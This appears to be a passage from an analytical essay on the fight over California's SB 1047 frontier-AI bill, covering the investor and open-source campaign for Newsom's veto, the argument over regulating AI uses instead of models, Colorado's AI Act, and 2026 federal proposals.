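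Midha had predicted that most startups would "simply have to relocate". If founders were going to leave any state that regulated large models at all, many should have left after SB 53, and departures on that scale would be hard to miss. But he and his firm objected above all to liability for harm done with a model. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty of reasonable care or its damages, and SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million. A first year under SB 53 without mass departures is therefore evidence against the broadest forecast, but weak evidence of how founders, or the companies that supply their models, would have behaved under SB 1047.

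## The campaign for a veto, and the case for regulating uses

Writers and open-source groups objected to SB 1047 before most investors did. By about the start of May 2024, the newsletter From the New World was urging readers to block the bill. The AI Alliance, a group of AI companies and university laboratories, published its concerns that month, mainly about the burden on open-source developers, and repeated them when the bill reached Newsom. The early objections had little visible effect in Sacramento, where the Senate passed the bill almost unanimously in May.

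The opposition grew in June, when investors joined. On 21 June, Y Combinator, which was an early backer of Airbnb and Dropbox and has its offices in Wiener's district, published a letter signed by more than 140 AI founders. According to Politico's newsletter *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), they warned that the bill "could gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent". Wiener had amended the bill days before, but Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reported that the signatories still saw a threat to open-source AI and to competition.

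Wiener went to Y Combinator in July to answer founders. Local News Matters reported that he said he was open to dropping the Frontier Model Division, and he dropped it in August. He also reminded them that people had predicted an exodus of technology companies before California passed its 2018 privacy law, but the companies had stayed.

Andreessen Horowitz ran the most public campaign, with an open letter in late June, a website, podcasts and social media posts. Wiener was comparing the dispute to the gang war in *West Side Story* by mid-July, when *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) described it.

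On 6 August, the National Venture Capital Association wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee (NVCA, 2024). It said that more than 4,200 Californian AI startups had raised $159 billion since 2020, and that even a slight migration out of the state could reduce tax revenue. The letter's account of the bill was out of date. It used the title Wiener had given the bill in February, and it objected to certifying that a model had no "hazardous capability", a test from the exemption that lawmakers had removed in June.

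On 12 September, NVCA (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill, even though the August amendments had met some of its objections. This letter was shorter than its earlier one, discussed no particular provision, and warned generally about uncertainty, compliance costs and liability. According to Goldman, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had said that summer that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". That description fits the association's two letters fairly well, but not Andreessen Horowitz's August letter, which went through the text clause by clause.

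The *Open Letter* asking for a veto had 228 signatures by mid-September, though at least four people are listed twice. Its central sentence follows Andreessen Horowitz's June letter almost word for word, including the phrase "a downstream chilling effect not only on AI investment and expansion". The wording was therefore hardly spontaneous, but many of the signers came from outside venture capital, including the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Ion Stoica. The founder of Nous Research, a developer of open models, wrote that the company had begun moving its offices out of California because of the bill.

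Guo's documented statements do not place her anywhere in this campaign, although Mike Knoop, a guest on her podcast, signed the open letter.

### Conway, Pelosi and the private lobbying

The private side of the campaign is harder to document. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), a news report on the veto, names Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan of Y Combinator and Ron Conway among the bill's opponents. Conway, a San Francisco investor, had supported both Newsom and Wiener. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account relies on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, says Conway gave $200,000 to fight Newsom's recall in 2021 and helped rally the technology industry against it. The blog says only that he "apparently" lobbied against SB 1047.

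Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom, as a lobbyist, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, which is strongly critical of the veto. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, but that sum also covered dozens of other policies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

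Nancy Pelosi, the San Francisco congresswoman and former Speaker of the House, called the bill "ill informed" and urged Newsom not to sign it. Her statement praised Fei-Fei Li as California's leading AI academic but did not mention that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's startup, World Labs. Pelosi's opposition helped the investors because she was a senior Democrat, which made the bill harder to defend as a party cause.

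### The supporters

The bill had prominent supporters too. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, backed it in August. So did Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI that year and particularly wanted the whistleblower protections. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it, and more than a hundred Hollywood figures signed a letter in its favor in September. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, also endorsed it, calling the decision a "tough call". Startups were divided. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post by supporters, lists Imbue, Magic.dev and Notion among the bill's supporters.

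Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that regulation of this kind was premature. After the August amendments, the company was cautiously supportive according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), and considered the bill good on balance according to the supporters' post. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reports that Anthropic's letter to Newsom declined to explicitly support or oppose the final text. These accounts are compatible, since a company can think a bill does more good than harm without endorsing it.

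Public opinion seems to have favoured the bill. Brice cites a YouGov poll in which nearly 80 percent of voters nationally supported it. Astral Codex Ten reports that a poll of Californians, with wording both sides had agreed on, found 62 percent in favour and 25 percent against. The 62 percent figure is probably more reliable.

### Regulating applications instead of models

Many opponents said they wanted a different kind of AI regulation. In its August letter, the NVCA asked lawmakers to focus on "specific high-risk applications", and several signers of the open letter wrote the same.

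Andrew Ng argued for regulating uses with a motor analogy in *Blenders Versus Bombs*. He called the motor a technology and the blender an application, and argued that an inspector can find out whether a blender is safe, but not by examining its motor. Ng therefore wanted the law to regulate risky applications, such as those in health care, and to ban some outright, as it does with certain munitions. He told Goldman he would welcome a law against non-consensual deepfake pornography. Wiener answered that other bills before the legislature dealt with deepfakes and discrimination, and that one bill could not do everything.

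Jeremy Howard, who helped develop the fine-tuning method behind today's language models, distinguishes releasing a model from deploying a system in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024). A developer releases a model by giving other people its weights and code, as with Llama, and deploys a system by running the model as part of a product or service, such as ChatGPT. Weights do nothing until somebody runs them, so in Howard's view harm can only follow deployment. Whoever deploys a system can also add human oversight and monitor its inputs and outputs.

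Howard proposed changing "covered model" to "covered system", adding up the computing behind all the models in a system, and not regulating the release of models. This was a narrower change than Ng wanted, because it would have kept the bill's size threshold without distinguishing between high-risk and low-risk uses. It would also have covered a laboratory that ran a dangerous model internally. Its main effect would have been to exempt companies that publish weights while still regulating those that sell access. Howard later added that, according to the Assembly privacy committee, the bill's definitions had always been meant for systems. The final text still regulated release.

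Supporters replied that neither approach deals with people who want to do harm. Astral Codex Ten gave the example of Meta publishing a model and al-Qaeda fine-tuning it for terrorism. A rule on uses would put the duty on al-Qaeda, which already breaks many laws and is unlikely to obey a Californian one. thezvi argued that people can quickly adapt a sufficiently capable model to any purpose. Howard had conceded part of this, writing that another developer could always remove the safeguards from open-source software.

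Ng's approach is better for biased hiring software or an unsafe medical device, because the business using the system is known, understands the setting and can pay a fine. It works badly for biological weapons, where the user is hidden and the use is already a serious crime, so another prohibition adds almost nothing. But the developer can test before release whether a model gives expert help with a pathogen. That ability is a property of the model, even if the harm depends on how someone uses it. Ng's motor is a poor comparison here, because a bomb-maker can buy a motor anywhere, while the bill excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

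Rules on uses also apply to far more companies than SB 1047, which would have covered a handful of developers. A law on high-risk uses covers the banks, clinics and employers that buy AI products, many of them small. thezvi expected something like the European Union's AI Act, with a growing list of things every business must ensure its AI does or does not do. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, shared this fear and pointed out that California already required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI.

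### What Newsom wrote, and what moved him

Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for the veto. First, the bill singled out models by their cost and the computing power behind them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security. Second, the bill did not consider whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. It applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions", he wrote, "so long as a large system deploys it".

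That second reason is close to the argument in the NVCA's August letter. The first overlaps with the investors' complaint that the number of operations is a poor measure of danger. But Andreessen Horowitz feared that the thresholds would come to include small companies, while Newsom objected that they left out small models.

He also agreed with Wiener on several points, writing that safety protocols "must be adopted", that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. OpenAI and the NVCA, by contrast, had both wanted a consistent national approach. In the message, he did not mention open models, startups or liability for other people's misuse, which were the main subjects of the letters against the bill.

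Newsom's two reasons are consistent if he wanted a law on risky uses of models of any size. Such a law would have applied to many startups. His remark about basic functions was misleading, however, because the bill did not regulate functions. A shop that used a covered model for customer service would have had no duties under the bill.

Supporters of the bill doubted that Newsom meant what he said about small models. thezvi recalled that Newsom had worried about the bill's "chilling effect" a few weeks earlier, and Astral Codex Ten could think of nobody who opposed SB 1047 for being too lenient on small developers. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, gives their suspicion some support because it also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But he may have changed his mind, and SB 53 demands much less of developers.

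Newsom came under heavy pressure. KQED reported that industry insiders lobbied his office intensely during the month he had to decide, and a few days before the veto he said the bill had "created its own weather system". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that observers considered lobbying by technology and venture capital firms, and opposition from California's members of Congress, key factors in the decision. But those observers were inferring his motives. The case against Conway and Kinney rests on their closeness to Newsom, and no account reports what either of them said to him about the bill.

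Newsom had some of his doubts before the investors' main campaign. At a symposium on generative AI in May, weeks before the letters from Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, he warned that overregulation could put California "in a perilous position", but added that the state had an obligation to lead. The investors may have strengthened an inclination he already had.

In December 2024, Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, discussed the investors' role. He said that a venture capitalist is obviously biased and should not drive the conversation about regulation, "but in that case I was actually driving the conversation" (Brice, 2024, *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*). He hoped academics and technologists would take over. His remark is good evidence of how far investors shaped the public debate, but he did not say that they had persuaded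 Newsom.

### Colorado's attempt to regulate uses

Colorado's AI Act is the closest thing to a test of regulating uses of AI. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, four months before Newsom's veto. It applied to AI systems of any size that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance or health care. It required both the developers of these systems and the businesses that used them to guard against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats protected groups.

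The Act never took effect. Polis had signed it with reservations, and lawmakers postponed it from February to June 2026 after failing to agree on a revision. In April 2026 Musk's company xAI sued to stop it. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April while the case continued. On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the state's new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the remaining rules cover transparency, documentation and consumer rights, and apply when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about somebody. People can correct wrong data and sometimes ask a human to reconsider the decision. The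 privacy group EPIC objects that the law exempts many of the industries likely to use such tools, and that only the attorney general can enforce it.

Businesses are contesting even this version. In October 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months to comply after the state publishes its final rules, and complained that the state had not estimated the cost to businesses (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Technology and banking groups have made similar requests, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The law is still due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

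Colorado's experience supports the warning that rules on uses would burden a wide range of businesses, or at least that those businesses would fight them. It is weaker evidence on whether regulating uses can work. The original Act was an ambitious law about discrimination, and a narrower one might have survived. The Act also wasn't designed to prevent the catastrophes that SB 1047 targeted.

### Federal proposals in 2026

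The main federal proposals, like SB 1047, put duties on the developers of the most advanced models. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan cosponsored. The bill varied duties with the developer's size and set uniform national standards for audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

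The coalition that had backed SB 1047 wanted more. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent Senate leaders a letter whose signers included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode AI. They called for the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits, without weakening stronger state laws.

By December, Congress had three serious proposals before it, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

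| Proposal | Who checks the model | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (2024) | The developer, with yearly outside audits of compliance | The developer decides that no unreasonable risk remains |
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Government approval |
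| SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The model meets government safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Casado called SB 1047 the worst AI proposal of 2024 because of its liability rule, and the SAFE AI Act goes further than SB 1047 in several respects. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

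None of the three is law, so they show only how some legislators' thinking has changed. After the veto, supporters of SB 1047 warned that the industry had turned down the mildest bill it would ever get. The MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would be considerably stricter than SB 1047, but SB 53, the law California has since passed, is milder.
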